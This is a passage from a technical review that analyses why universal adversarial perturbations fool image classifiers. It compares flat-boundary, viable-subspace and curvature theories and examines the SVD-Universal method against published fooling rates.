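The measurements on CaffeNet allow a rough test. If the span of the first 100 singular vectors contains all of the normals, a random vector v of norm 2000 in that span is long enough to cross the boundary for about 80% of the images, provided it points toward the boundary. It points the wrong way for half of those, which gives the earlier estimate of about 40%. The measured rate is 38%. The predicted average cannot exceed 50% at any length, because at most one of v and −v crosses the boundary for each image.

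The same model fails badly for a random vector from the whole space. Such a vector moves an image by only about 5 of the 52 units to the boundary, so crossing would take a draw ten standard deviations from the mean. The model predicts no fooling, but the measured rate was 10%, so some images must lie much closer to the boundary than the rest. A random vector of this norm almost never moves an image by more than 15 units, and at most half of the nearby images move in the right direction. So about a fifth of all images must lie within 15 units of the boundary to give a rate of 10%.

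This correction changes what the 38% implies about the subspace. If every image is 52 units from the boundary, a 38% rate means the 100 directions hold about 70% of the normals' squared length. If a fifth of the images lie at the boundary and the rest are 52 units away, the same rate means they hold a little under half.

The distance of 52 is uncertain. The average length of DeepFool's vectors for CaffeNet implies about 135, if both papers scaled their images the same way. At that distance, the flat model predicts at most 25% for the subspace test, well below the measured 38%. So the agreement between the predicted 40% and the measured 38% is weak evidence for the flat model. The universal perturbation's 85% is even harder to explain with this model, unless one vector has the right sign for most images or pushes them across boundaries other than the nearest.

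### Viable subspaces

The 2017 theorem requires almost every normal to lie mostly in S. A spectrum cannot show this, because it describes the normals only on average. Dohmatob and colleagues replaced the theorem's condition with one that allows exceptions.

They study a two-class classifier f and an attacker who wants to move images from its positive side to its negative side. They replace the boundary normal with the gradient direction at the image, η(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖. The two directions are the same up to sign for a linear classifier, but they differ for a network if the gradient changes direction between the image and the boundary. η(x) is much easier to compute because it requires no search for the nearest boundary point.

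A subspace V is viable at level α, with failure share q, if the projection of η(x) onto V has length at least α for all but a share q of the positive images. For most of these images, an attacker who moves only within V can lower f at a rate of at least α times the norm of the full gradient.

The spectrum comes in through their first theorem. Let s be the sum of the k largest eigenvalues of the average of ηηᵀ over the positive images. This is the share of squared length that the first k singular vectors of the gradient directions hold. For any α below √s, the span of these k vectors is viable at level α with

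q ≤ (1 − s)/(1 − α²).

The squared length of the projection has mean s over the images. It is below α² for the fraction q that are failures and at most 1 for the others, so s ≤ qα² + (1 − q), and solving for q gives the bound.

| Share s in the first k directions | Level α | Images guaranteed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | at least 44% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | at least 73% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | at least 80% |
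| 0.01 | 0.05 | at least 0.75% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 or more | none |

The theorem gives a useful guarantee when s = 0.8 but guarantees almost nothing when s = 0.01, although an attacker may still do very well there. In the invented example with a shared vector c, c accounts for 1% of the squared length, and every image's gradient direction has a projection of 0.1 on it. But s would also be 0.01 if 1% of the gradient directions were equal to c and the rest were perpendicular to it. The theorem has to hold in both cases, so it can guarantee only what is true in the worse one. With a large perturbation budget, where a tiny α is enough, the guaranteed share of images is about s.

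Dohmatob and colleagues call the matrix a covariance matrix, but their proof uses the plain average of ηηᵀ, without subtracting the mean direction. Their experiments do subtract it. The guarantee still holds, because subtracting the mean can only lower s, but it may become much weaker. When all the images come from the same side of the boundary, the gradients should tend to agree in sign, which makes their mean the obvious candidate for a universal perturbation.

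### From alignment to a fooling rate

Even if the normals are aligned, a small shared perturbation may not change an image's label, because the image may be far from the boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues estimate this distance with the margin f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, which would be exact if f were linear. DeepFool uses the same estimate for its first step.

For a linear f, an attacker who moves within V reaches the boundary after a distance of at most margin/α. An image is therefore within reach of a budget ε if its margin is at most αε. For other functions, the gradient may weaken along the way. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance, then after a distance t along the best direction in V, f has fallen at least to

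f(x) − pt + Lt²/2,

where p is the length of the gradient's projection onto V. Take f(x) = 1, a gradient of length 1 and α = 0.5, so that p = 0.5. With L = 0 the attacker reaches the boundary at t = 2. With L = 0.1 the expression reaches zero at about 2.8. With L = 0.2 it never does, and the proof guarantees nothing for this image. Whenever the expression does reach zero, it does so by t = 2·margin/α, so the worst price of a changing gradient is a factor of two.

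This gives the general bound that, for a gradient-length threshold β and budgets ε up to αβ/L, the fooling rate is at least the share of images with a margin of at most αε/2, minus q, minus the share whose gradient is shorter than β. A second version assumes that the gradient changes by at most θ within some radius around each image, which replaces the factor α/2 with α − θ/β. If α = 0.5 and θ/β = 0.1, a budget of 2.5 times the margin is enough, compared with 2 for a linear function. If α is only 0.1, the same change in the gradient removes the guarantee.

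The fooling rate in these bounds is the fraction of images whose label can be changed by some vector in V of length up to ε, and that vector can differ between images. The result concerns a universal direction only when k = 1, and even then the sign and length can differ between images. The relevant number for universal perturbations is therefore the share held by the first singular vector alone, not by the first hundred.

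The paper originally studied a different kind of attack, which can query a network but cannot see its gradients. SimBA, one such attack, succeeded more than 98% of the time on ImageNet while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000. The theory explains why so few are enough. A random subspace of k dimensions, out of d in total, is viable at a level of about √(k/d). For k = 1,665 this is 0.105, so the shortest perturbation inside the subspace is about 9.5 times the minimal one. This factor, √(d/k), also appears in a theorem about linear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). More dimensions help the attacker in a random subspace but hurt in the 2017 theorem, because there the vector is random and the subspace is built from the normals.

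For convex f, Dohmatob and colleagues also proved a converse. If no gradient has more than a share α̃ of its length in V, the fooling rate is at most the share of images whose margin is at most α̃ε. Alignment is therefore necessary as well as sufficient in this case. The boundary of a convex f bends away from the positive images, so the converse doesn't cover boundaries that bend towards them.

### Which networks meet the conditions

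Dohmatob and colleagues checked their conditions for wide networks with random weights, with or without a trained output layer, and for two-layer networks whose weights barely change during training (the "lazy regime"). They could not extend the proof to fully trained networks, and they say that going from two classes to many is non-trivial.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves three bounds for convolutional networks with random weights, each with high probability. The output is at most a constant a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 within that distance, so moving against the gradient brings the output to zero within 1.5a/C. This gives a short perturbation for each input, but different inputs don't necessarily share one,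 which would require their gradients to be aligned.

### A theorem without normals

The 2022 version of the paper by Dohmatob and colleagues contains another theorem, which the 2023 conference version omits. The theorem assumes that the positive region is compact (closed and bounded) and that the images in it are uniformly distributed, but it assumes nothing about normals or gradients.

If we shift every point in a ball of radius 1 by the same vector of length ε, the points that stay inside the ball end up in the overlap of the ball and its shifted copy. This overlap fits into a ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4), so it contains at most a fraction (1 − ε²/4)^(d/2) of the original ball's volume, which is less than e^(−dε²/8). At ε = 4/√d, at least 86% of the points leave the ball. For d = 150,528, that is a shift of about 1% of the radius, and its direction doesn't matter.

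For other shapes, the proof uses the Riesz–Sobolev rearrangement inequality, which implies that, among all regions of the same volume, a ball has the largest average overlap with its shifted copies. Every other region therefore loses at least as many points on average as the ball does. By the theorem, some direction has a fooling rate of at least 1 − e^(−dε²/(32R²)), where R is the radius of the ball with the same volume as the region.

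This is a true universal perturbation, with the same sign and length for all images. But the same reasoning would imply that random vectors also fool most images. The set of all possible images is a cube with sides of 255, and a ball of the same volume has a radius of about 24,000. If a class region lay inside this cube and met the theorem's conditions, a random vector of norm 2000 would move practically every image out of it. On CaffeNet, such vectors changed only 10% of labels. The theorem may not apply here because natural images are far from uniformly distributed, and a network's class regions can extend beyond the range of pixel values.

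Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that the density need not be uniform, only bounded away from zero. This weaker assumption would still exclude data confined to a thin part of the region. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes two related existence proofs that also depend on assumptions about the data, one for data on concentric spheres and another for data in a cube with bounded class densities. It adds that attempts to measure whether real data behave this way have used only low-resolution images.

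### The experiments

Dohmatob and colleagues compared their margin bounds with actual attacks. In one set of experiments, they used random subspaces to attack two-layer networks (784 inputs, 100 hidden units) on simulated data and LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from eights. The fooling rate was above the bound in every case.

For the second set, they split handwritten digits into ten problems of the form "this digit or any other". They took the top eigenvector of the gradient directions, whose eigenvalue stood out in the spectrum, and used it as a universal perturbation on separate test images. The fooling rate rose quickly with the perturbation budget and again stayed above the bound. They report that the bounds also held for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

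According to the appendix, Dohmatob and colleagues drew the bounds by setting θ to zero and the radius to infinity, which amounts to treating each network as linear around every image. The curves are therefore predictions of a linear model, not guarantees proved for these networks. The real fooling rates exceeded the curves, which is still informative because a gradient that faded quickly away from the image would have pushed the rates below them. The authors attribute the gap to using only first-order information.

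## Does the curvature of the boundary explain more than its normals?

The curvature of the boundary can explain how one fixed vector fools far more than half of the images, which correlated normals do not explain. When the boundary bends around an image, adding or subtracting the same sideways vector moves the image across it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a theorem about this in 2017 and tested it on one small network, where directions of high curvature worked better than the normals. Later measurements on other networks suggest that the directions of high curvature are largely the same as those of the normals.

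### A circle around the image

Take an image x at distance 1 from the boundary, and the plane that contains the boundary normal and a direction v perpendicular to it. If the boundary is a straight line in this plane, a push along v runs parallel to it and never crosses it. If the boundary is a circle with x inside, a long enough push along v in either direction crosses it. Curvature is positive when the boundary bends towards the image, as the circle does. It is negative when the boundary bends away, and a push along v then moves the image further from the boundary.

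Let R be the radius of the circle, measured in units of x's distance to the boundary. The circle's centre is R − 1 away from x, on the side opposite the nearest boundary point. By Pythagoras, a sideways push of length t reaches the circle when (R − 1)² + t² = R², so t = √(2R − 1). This is 3 for R = 5 and about 10 for R = 50. CaffeNet's universal perturbation is about 39 times as long as the estimated distance to the boundary, and a sideways push of that length would cross a circle with R of about 760. Very slight curvature can therefore be enough for a sideways push to cross the boundary.

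The radius cannot be less than 1, because the opposite side of the circle would then be closer to x than the supposed nearest point. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) likewise note that a network's decision boundary can have positive curvature at the point nearest an image only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to that point.

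### The curved-boundary theorem

The curved boundary model replaces the boundary near each image with a quadratic surface. Let F be the score of the rival class minus the score of the current one, so that F is negative at x, zero on the boundary and positive beyond it. Let H be the Hessian of F, the matrix of its second derivatives, at the boundary point x + r. The model assumes that x + v has a different label from x whenever

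(v − r)ᵀH(v − r) + α r·(v − r) ≥ 0, where α = ‖∇F‖/‖r‖,

for all v up to some length ρ. The definition in the paper has ≤ here, but the proof uses ≥. Setting H to zero shows that ≥ is right, because the condition then becomes r·v ≥ ‖r‖², which holds exactly when v reaches a flat boundary.

As in the flat-boundary theorem, the distance to the boundary is 1 for every image. Let S be a subspace of m dimensions. Suppose that, for almost every image, at least a share 1 − β of the directions v in S satisfy uᵀHu/α ≥ κ‖u‖² for every vector u in the plane of r and v. If the model holds far enough out, there is a vector v with

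‖v‖ ≤ √(2 log(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

that changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the images. This v has the same sign for every image, so it is a universal perturbation and not only a universal direction. The theorem assumes nothing about the normals.

For m = 20 and δ = 0.2, the square root is 0.48, so the bound is 0.48 + 1 = 1.48 for κ = 1 and 4.8 + 3.2 = 8.0 for κ = 0.1. The flat-boundary theorem gives 37 for the same m and δ, and it applies only to a universal direction.

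However, κ = 1 is impossible. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the condition as a boundary that lies inside a disk of radius 1/κ, but their quadratic leaves out the factor ½ of a second-order expansion, so the disk's radius is 1/(2κ). With κ = 1, the disk's edge would pass through the image. The radius must be at least 1, so κ can be at most 0.5.

| κ | Radius of the disk | Sideways push that leaves the disk | Bound for m = 20, δ = 0.2 |
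|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 3 | 8.0 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 9.9 | 58 |

Like the flat proof, this one averages over random vectors in S. For a vector of length ρ that has cosine c with the normal, the label changes if

κρ² + (1 − 2κ)cρ − (1 − κ) ≥ 0.

The first term comes from the curvature and is the same for v and −v. The second is negative when v points away from the nearest boundary point, but in m dimensions c is below −√(2 log(2/δ)/m) with probability at most δ. The bound is a length at which the curvature term exceeds the distance to the boundary plus the magnitude of the second term when c equals that threshold.

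A larger m therefore lowers the bound, whereas it raises the bound in the flat-boundary theorem. A vector can reach a flat boundary only through its component along the normal, and for random vectors of a given length this component tends to shrink as the dimension grows. When the boundary surrounds the image, a smaller component also means that a vector pointing the wrong way moves less in that direction. In practice m is limited, because the boundary has strong positive curvature in only a few directions.

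The bound is also loose. For κ = 0.1 and m = 20, if the boundary is exactly the disk, a random vector of length 3.8 already changes the label with about 80% probability.

The theorem's condition is stricter than positive curvature at the nearest boundary point. It applies to every u in the plane, including the normal, and the second derivative of F along the normal is not a curvature of the boundary. The quadratic model must also hold up to a distance equal to the bound, which is eight times the distance to the boundary when κ = 0.1, and a curvature measured at one point cannot confirm that it does.

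### The test on LeNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such a subspace in the LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. They took 100 training images, found the nearest boundary point to each, and computed the Hessian there. They projected each Hessian onto the plane tangent to the boundary, which removes the normal direction, and averaged the results. The eigenvectors of this average with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the boundary, on average, bends most strongly towards the images.

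They then measured the curvature near 1,000 validation images, in random directions from the span of the first m eigenvectors. The average curvature was clearly positive when m was small, so the directions found on 100 images carried over to new ones.

To test the attack, they drew random vectors from this span and scaled them to one fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool the network on most images. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images, about as many as the 2016 algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 training images for this network. Random vectors of the same length from the span of the first singular vectors of the normal matrix fooled it on fewer images.

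The flat model cannot easily explain a fooling rate of 85%, since it limits the rate for random vectors to 50% on average. Either many images cross a boundary in both directions, or they cross boundaries other than the nearest.

The curvature needed is modest. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 numbers, so if the boundary is flat, random noise must be about 55 times as long as the distance to the boundary. A fifth of that is 11 distances, and a sideways push of this length is enough to exit a disk with a radius of about 61 distances. With m = 20, the theorem would guarantee success at this length only for a radius of about 7 distances or less, so the attack may well work where the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

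They also plotted cross-sections of the boundary in the plane spanned by r(x) and a universal perturbation, for CaffeNet on ImageNet and LeNet on CIFAR-10. The perturbations came from the 2016 algorithm, which does not search for curvature. The boundary bent strongly towards the image in these planes but was almost flat in planes spanned by r(x) and a random direction. This is the only direct evidence in the paper that curvature matters for an ImageNet network's universal perturbations, and it consists of example images, not a fooling rate.

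### Why one network has many universal perturbations

A subspace in which most directions fool the network also explains why different universal perturbations for the same network can be nearly perpendicular. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew several from their LeNet subspace and found cosines below 0.1 between them, as they had for the perturbations that the 2016 algorithm produced for GoogLeNet. Two random vectors from a 100-dimensional subspace typically have a cosine of about 0.1, and the subspace can hold 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also argued that retraining on a few universal perturbations had helped so little because an attacker can still use the rest of the subspace.

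Small cosines alone are weak evidence for a subspace. In the invented example with a single shared vector c, a perturbation of length 2000 needed a component of only 520 along c. Two such perturbations would have a cosine of 0.07 if the rest of each were unrelated, although both depend on the same direction. The high fooling rate of random vectors from the subspace is better evidence, because it shows that other directions in the subspace also fool the network.

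### Curvature in a network made of flat pieces

Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its boundary is made of flat pieces. The second derivatives are zero inside each piece and undefined where two pieces meet, so the average Hessian, taken literally, would be zero.

Jetley and colleagues, who worked with Moosavi-Dezfooli's code, explain that they and the earlier papers estimate curvature by computing the gradient at two nearby points and dividing the change by the distance between them. This finite-difference method treats the boundary as a smooth surface that approximates the flat pieces, much as a circle approximates a polygon with many sides. It also avoids storing the Hessian, which has about 23 billion entries for an ImageNet network, because the eigenvector routine needs only Hessian-vector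 products.

A second derivative estimated from the slopes at two points depends on the distance between them. If the slope jumps from −1 to 1 at a single join, the estimate is 2 for points 1 apart and 20 for points 0.1 apart. It becomes stable only when the points are far enough apart to have many joins between them. It then measures the average bend over that distance, which is closer to what the theorem requires than the curvature at a point.

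Dohmatob and colleagues object that the curvature condition in the 2017 theory is hard to verify because it refers to the closest boundary point of an arbitrary image. This is fair, since DeepFool only approximates that point and the quadratic model must hold well beyond it. They also object that the theory requires the subspace to be aligned with the network's gradients. That is true of the flat-boundary theorem but not of the curved-boundary one.

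They also report that the gradient of trained ReLU networks is nearly constant around each input, but this doesn't rule out curvature that matters over larger steps. If the boundary is a circle whose radius is 760 times its distance from the image, then in units of that distance it departs from a straight line by less than 0.001 over a sideways step of 1, but by about 1 over a step of 39, which brings it level with the image. A network can therefore look linear near each image and still have boundaries that a universal perturbation crosses in both directions.

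### Tests on other networks

In a companion study, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, much of the same group (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) computed the curvature in all directions at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for LeNet and Network in Network (NiN). The boundary was almost flat in most directions, and in the rest, negative curvature outweighed positive. They saw the same imbalance on ImageNet. These results are compatible with the curved-boundary theorem, which needs positive curvature in only a few shared directions.

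They then combined the most curved directions at 100 training images into a matrix and used its first 200 singular vectors as a subspace. Noise inside this subspace changed far more of LeNet's labels than noise of equal length perpendicular to it. Their curvature measure ignores sign, so the subspace may include directions in which the boundary bends away from the image.

Fawzi and colleagues also measured how much of an ordinary adversarial perturbation, made for a single image, lies in the 200 curved directions. The projection onto these directions had 64% of the perturbation's length for LeNet and 60% for NiN, compared with 25% for random noise. That is roughly 41% and 36% of the squared length, in 6.5% of the dimensions. The normals therefore point largely into the curved subspace, so it is difficult to say that one explains universal perturbations and the other doesn't.

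Paiton and colleagues made the newest measurements, on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They argue that earlier curvature estimates, including those of Moosavi-Dezfooli's group, contain errors, and they checked their own formula on simple surfaces with known curvature. They agree that in normally trained networks, boundaries near images tend to have negative curvature on average, though every boundary point has positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others. They leave networks with non-smooth units such as ReLU to future work.

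Paiton and colleagues also searched for many perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close to a given image, each time taking the shortest perturbation perpendicular to all the previous ones. The distance to the boundary grew slowly over 50 directions. A linear classifier with ten classes could have at most nine such directions, because moving perpendicular to all the normals never reaches a boundary. So the boundary is close to an image in far more directions than a linear classifier allows, even though its average curvature at the points measured is negative. However, they found these directions separately for each image and did not test whether different images share them.

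### The same directions from both methods

Jetley and colleagues ran the most useful independent test, on several networks and datasets. For each class c, they moved images of other classes to the boundary with c, averaged the Hessians there, and computed the eigenvectors of the average. They then moved images along these directions by varying amounts and recorded the class scores.

Pushing an image in either direction along the axis of most positive curvature raised the score of class c until it overtook the other classes. Pushes along the axis of most negative curvature moved images out of class c, and pushes along flat directions had almost no effect over a wide range. The curves of score against push size had nearly the same shape for different images and differed mainly in height, as if each score were a function of the image's component along that direction plus a function of everything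 else. A push along such a direction has almost the same effect on every image, which also explains why universal perturbations produce a few dominant labels.

The networks also rely on these directions for ordinary classification. When Jetley and colleagues projected images onto the most curved directions of each class, the networks often kept most of their accuracy with relatively few directions. The flattest directions were much less useful. Universal, DeepFool and FGSM perturbations all had large components in the directions that mattered for accuracy.

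They then replaced the Hessians with a singular value decomposition of stacked DeepFool perturbations, which is close to decomposing the normal matrix. The leading singular vectors gave the same pattern of accuracy as the most curved directions. This comparison used classification accuracy, so it does not contradict the curved subspace's advantage over the normals on LeNet.

A made-up example shows how normals and curvature can point to the same direction. Suppose all images share a direction d, and each image also has its own direction. Let s be the position along d and y the position along the image's own direction. The boundary in the plane of these two directions is the parabola y = 1 − s²/20. Three images have y = 0 and s = −2, 0 and 2. The cosines of the angles between their normals and d are −0.21, 0 and 0.21.

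With many images like these, the normal matrix has a large singular value along d because the squared cosines add up, but the average normal has no component along d because the signs cancel. In the flat model, adding a multiple of d moves the image at s = −2 away from its boundary. On the parabola, a push of either 6.5 or −6.5 along d moves all three images across the boundary.

This pattern would explain two observations on CaffeNet that looked contradictory under the flat model. The sum of single-image attacks fooled few images, which suggests that the signs cancel, yet one fixed vector fooled 85%. The pattern may also explain the LeNet result, because the first singular vectors of N can include directions in which the boundary tilts without bending, and in those directions a fixed sign works for only some images.

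### What each account predicts

The flat-boundary and curvature explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when the attacker subtracts the perturbation v instead of adding it. If flat boundaries were the whole explanation, v and −v could both fool an image only by pushing it across different boundaries. In a linear classifier, they would also lead to different classes, because if adding v raises one class's score relative to another, subtracting v lowers it. If curvature is responsible, v and −v should fool many of the same images and send them to the same class, as the "frog" pattern did on CIFAR-10.

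The accounts also differ on how the effect grows with the length of the perturbation. Pushing an image toward a flat boundary closes the gap in proportion to the length of the push, but on a circle of radius R a sideways push of length t closes a gap of about t²/(2R). Halving the perturbation should therefore weaken the attack more under the curved model, because the gap it can close shrinks to a quarter instead of a half.

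For a linear classifier, only the normals predict universal directions. The bound in the curved-boundary theorem becomes infinite as κ goes to zero, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stress that this theorem does not generalize the flat-boundary one. Networks for handwritten digits may be closer to the linear case. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks for photographs respond alike to a pattern and its negative because contrast varies in nature. For example, a bird can be darker or lighter than the sky behind it. Digit images have a fixed contrast, and they note that networks trained on them may not respond this way. Dohmatob and colleagues tested the top eigenvector of the gradient directions on handwritten digits, where curvature may matter least, so its success there is weak evidence that a flat model would be enough for photographs.

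## Can a few per-image attacks be turned into a universal one by singular value decomposition?

Singular value decomposition can turn attacks on 64 images into a universal perturbation, but a much weaker one than the 2016 algorithm finds with 10,000 images. *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2020) calls this method SVD-Universal. It needs no training data and no access to the network's hidden layers. When both methods use the same 64 images, SVD-Universal fools about as many images as the 2016 algorithm, roughly a tenth of all images at the smallest norm tested and a third at the largest.

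### The method on four short vectors

SVD-Universal has five steps.

1. Take a few images, for example 64, and compute an attack vector for each with any single-image method. Kamath and colleagues used the gradient of the loss, FGSM and DeepFool.
2. Divide each vector by its length.
3. Stack the resulting unit vectors as the rows of a matrix.
4. Compute the top right singular vector v₁ of this matrix.
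5. Scale v₁ to the permitted norm and add it to every image.

With DeepFool attacks, v₁ estimates the first singular vector of the normal matrix N, because it doesn't matter whether the normals are rows or columns.

Take four images in two dimensions, and suppose that each has a flat boundary at the end of its attack vector.

| Image | Attack vector | Length | Unit vector | Cosine with v₁ | Push along v₁ that reaches the boundary |
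|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | (4, 3) | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 5.2 |
| 3 | (−6, −8) | 10 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1 | −10 |
| 4 | (−3, 4) | 5 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | 17.9 |

The right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of the sum of the outer products of the rows:

```
1.72   0.96
0.96   2.28
```

Multiplying this matrix by (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.8, 2.4), so (0.6, 0.8) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. The other eigenvector, (0.8, −0.6), has eigenvalue 1, so v₁ = (0.6, 0.8). Without step 2, image 3 would have had four times the weight of the others, because its attack vector is twice as long and the weight grows with the square of the length.

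The vector −v₁ = (−0.6, −0.8) is an equally valid answer, and the published algorithm doesn't specify which to use. An attacker can try both on the sample. At length 6, v₁ fools images 1 and 2, and −v₁ fools none. At length 18, v₁ fools three images, and −v₁ fools one.

An attacker who must use a single sign does better with the average of the four unit vectors than with the singular vector. The average points along (0.14, 0.99), and a push of only 7.1 in that direction fools images 1, 2 and 4. Images 1 and 3 need opposite pushes, so their vectors cancel in the average.

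### The loss in fooling rate

Let M be the average of the outer products of the unit attack vectors over all images. Its top eigenvalue λ is the average squared cosine between the attacks and the top eigenvector v. For n images, λ is the squared first singular value divided by n, which is 3/4 in the example. Let ε be the length of the longest attack vector, and choose any cosine δ between 0 and √λ. The first theorem of Kamath and colleagues concerns a perturbation of length ε/δ along v. Its fooling rate is at least the fooling rate of the original attack minus

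(1 − λ)/(1 − δ²).

To prove this, let q be the share of images whose attack vector has an absolute cosine below δ with v. Then q is at most (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²), by the averaging argument that Dohmatob and colleagues later used for the span of the top k eigenvectors. For every other image, a push of ε/δ along v, with the right sign, has a component of at least ε along the attack vector. This component is at least as long as the attack, so the push crosses the boundary if the boundary is flat or bends towards the image. The push therefore fails on at most a share q of the images.

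The bound is useful only if λ is close to 1. With λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the loss is at most 13%, for a perturbation twice as long as the longest attack. With λ = 0.5 and the same δ, the loss may be as high as 67%. Lowering δ to 0.1 makes the perturbation ten times as long as the longest attack, and the loss may still be as high as 51%. The guaranteed fooling rate never exceeds λ.

The theorem also gives only a universal direction. Kamath and colleagues write the perturbation as ±(ε/δ)v, but their proof picks the sign separately for each image. With one sign for all images, only half the rate is guaranteed, as in the flat-boundary theorem.

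The proof works only if the attack vector is perpendicular to the boundary. This is approximately true of DeepFool but not of FGSM, which Kamath and colleagues also include. Suppose the boundary is the line 3z₁ + 4z₂ = 7 and the image is at the origin. FGSM moves the image along (1, 1) and reaches the line at the point (1, 1). The perturbation (2, 0) has an equally large component along (1, 1), so under the theorem's assumption it should also change the label. But 3 × 2 = 6 is less than 7, so the label stays the same.

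### How many images are enough

An attacker has only a sample of images, so the computed vector is the top eigenvector of a sample average, not of M. Dohmatob and colleagues set this problem aside. The second theorem of Kamath and colleagues addresses it. With a number of images of order

log d / (η²λ),

the sample average differs from M by at most ηλ, with a fixed probability. This means that, for any direction, the average squared cosine in the sample is within ηλ of the true one. If the second eigenvalue of M is also at least γλ below the first, with γ > η, then the sample's top eigenvector is within about η/γ of the true one, up to its sign.

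The number of dimensions enters only through its logarithm, which is about 12 for ImageNet images. The gap between the top two eigenvalues matters because the top eigenvector is not well defined without it. If half of the attacks point along one axis and half along another, both eigenvalues are 0.5. A sample with 33 attacks along the first axis and 31 along the second then gives the first axis as the top eigenvector, and a sample with the opposite split gives the second.

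An attacker doesn't need a gap, because the sample's top eigenvector has a true average squared cosine of at least (1 − 2η)λ with or without one, and the first theorem's proof works for any vector with a known average squared cosine. The gap determines whether two attackers with different images find the same vector, but has little to do with how well each vector works.

Neither form of the guarantee covers 64 images. If the unstated constant is 1 and λ = 0.5, then η is about 0.6 for 64 images, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 2,400. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem with explicit constants. For unit vectors with 150,528 entries and a gap of 0.5 between the eigenvalues, that theorem requires about 209,000 images to guarantee an angle of about 6 degrees with 95% probability. Kamath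 and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem requires more images than their experiments needed.

### Spectra and fooling rates

Kamath and colleagues plotted the singular values of gradient, FGSM and DeepFool directions for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, first with 500 test images and then with 10,000. The singular values dropped similarly for all three attacks and both sample sizes. They took this as support for the condition that one or a few eigenvalues dominate M, but they did not state λ, which the shape of the curve does not determine. A first singular value of 10 means λ = 0.2 with 500 images but 0.01 with 10,000.

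For ImageNet, they computed each vector from 64 images and tested it on the validation set. They also ran the 2016 algorithm on the same 64 images and rescaled its result to the same lengths. The table shows the fooling rates at three 2-norms.

| Network | Method | Norm 18 | Norm 32 | Norm 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Gradient + SVD | 12% | 19% | 34% |
| | FGSM + SVD | 10% | 17% | 31% |
| | DeepFool + SVD | 12% | 20% | 37% |
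| | 2016 algorithm | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| VGG19 | Gradient + SVD | 13% | 21% | 38% |
| | FGSM + SVD | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| | DeepFool + SVD | 11% | 19% | 33% |
| | 2016 algorithm | 11% | 19% | 31% |
| ResNet50 | Gradient + SVD | 10% | 16% | 28% |
| | FGSM + SVD | 9% | 14% | 24% |
| | DeepFool + SVD | 10% | 17% | 29% |
| | 2016 algorithm | 9% | 16% | 28% |

The plain gradient, which takes one backward pass per image, does as well as DeepFool. FGSM is slightly worse throughout, perhaps because it keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries.

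These norms are in different units from those of 2016. Kamath and colleagues describe the pixel values as scaled to between 0 and 1 and give 450 as the average norm of an image, so 18 is 4% of the average. But 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1 have a norm of at most 388, so the 450 must refer to images after further preprocessing. Preprocessing for networks like these usually subtracts the average colour and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.225. In that case, a norm of 18 is about 1,000 on the 0–255 scale, half the 2016 limit, and a norm of 32 is about 1,800.

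The two tied attacks are both weak at that middle norm. Each changes VGG16's label on a fifth of the images, whereas the 2016 algorithm reached 90% with 10,000 images and a limit of 2000. The table also has no row for random vectors, and on CaffeNet a random vector of norm 2000 changed 10% of labels.

More images did not help SVD-Universal. On the ImageNet networks, samples of 128 and 1,024 images gave about the same fooling rates as 64. On CIFAR-10, 100 images raised the ResNet18's error rate about as much as 500 or 10,000 did. The method computes attacks only at the original images, and after a few dozen of them the top direction barely improves. The 2016 algorithm computes each update at an image that the current perturbation has already moved, so it can keep improving.

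*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) introduced a rival method that uses singular vectors of a hidden layer's Jacobian, and Kamath and colleagues also quoted its fooling rates in the first version of their paper. With 64 images and an ∞-norm of 10, it fooled VGG16 on 52% of images, VGG19 on 60% and ResNet50 on 44%. A perturbation that changes every value by 10 is about as long as one with their norm of 64, at which SVD-Universal had fooling rates of 24–38%.

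### Why the singular vector can work when λ is small

The theorem's bound is pessimistic when λ is small. In the invented example, where every normal has a cosine of 0.1 with the vector c, λ is 0.01, but a push along c ten times as long as each attack is enough if the signs are right. The bound is also stated in terms of the longest attack, although most images are much closer to the boundary than the furthest one.

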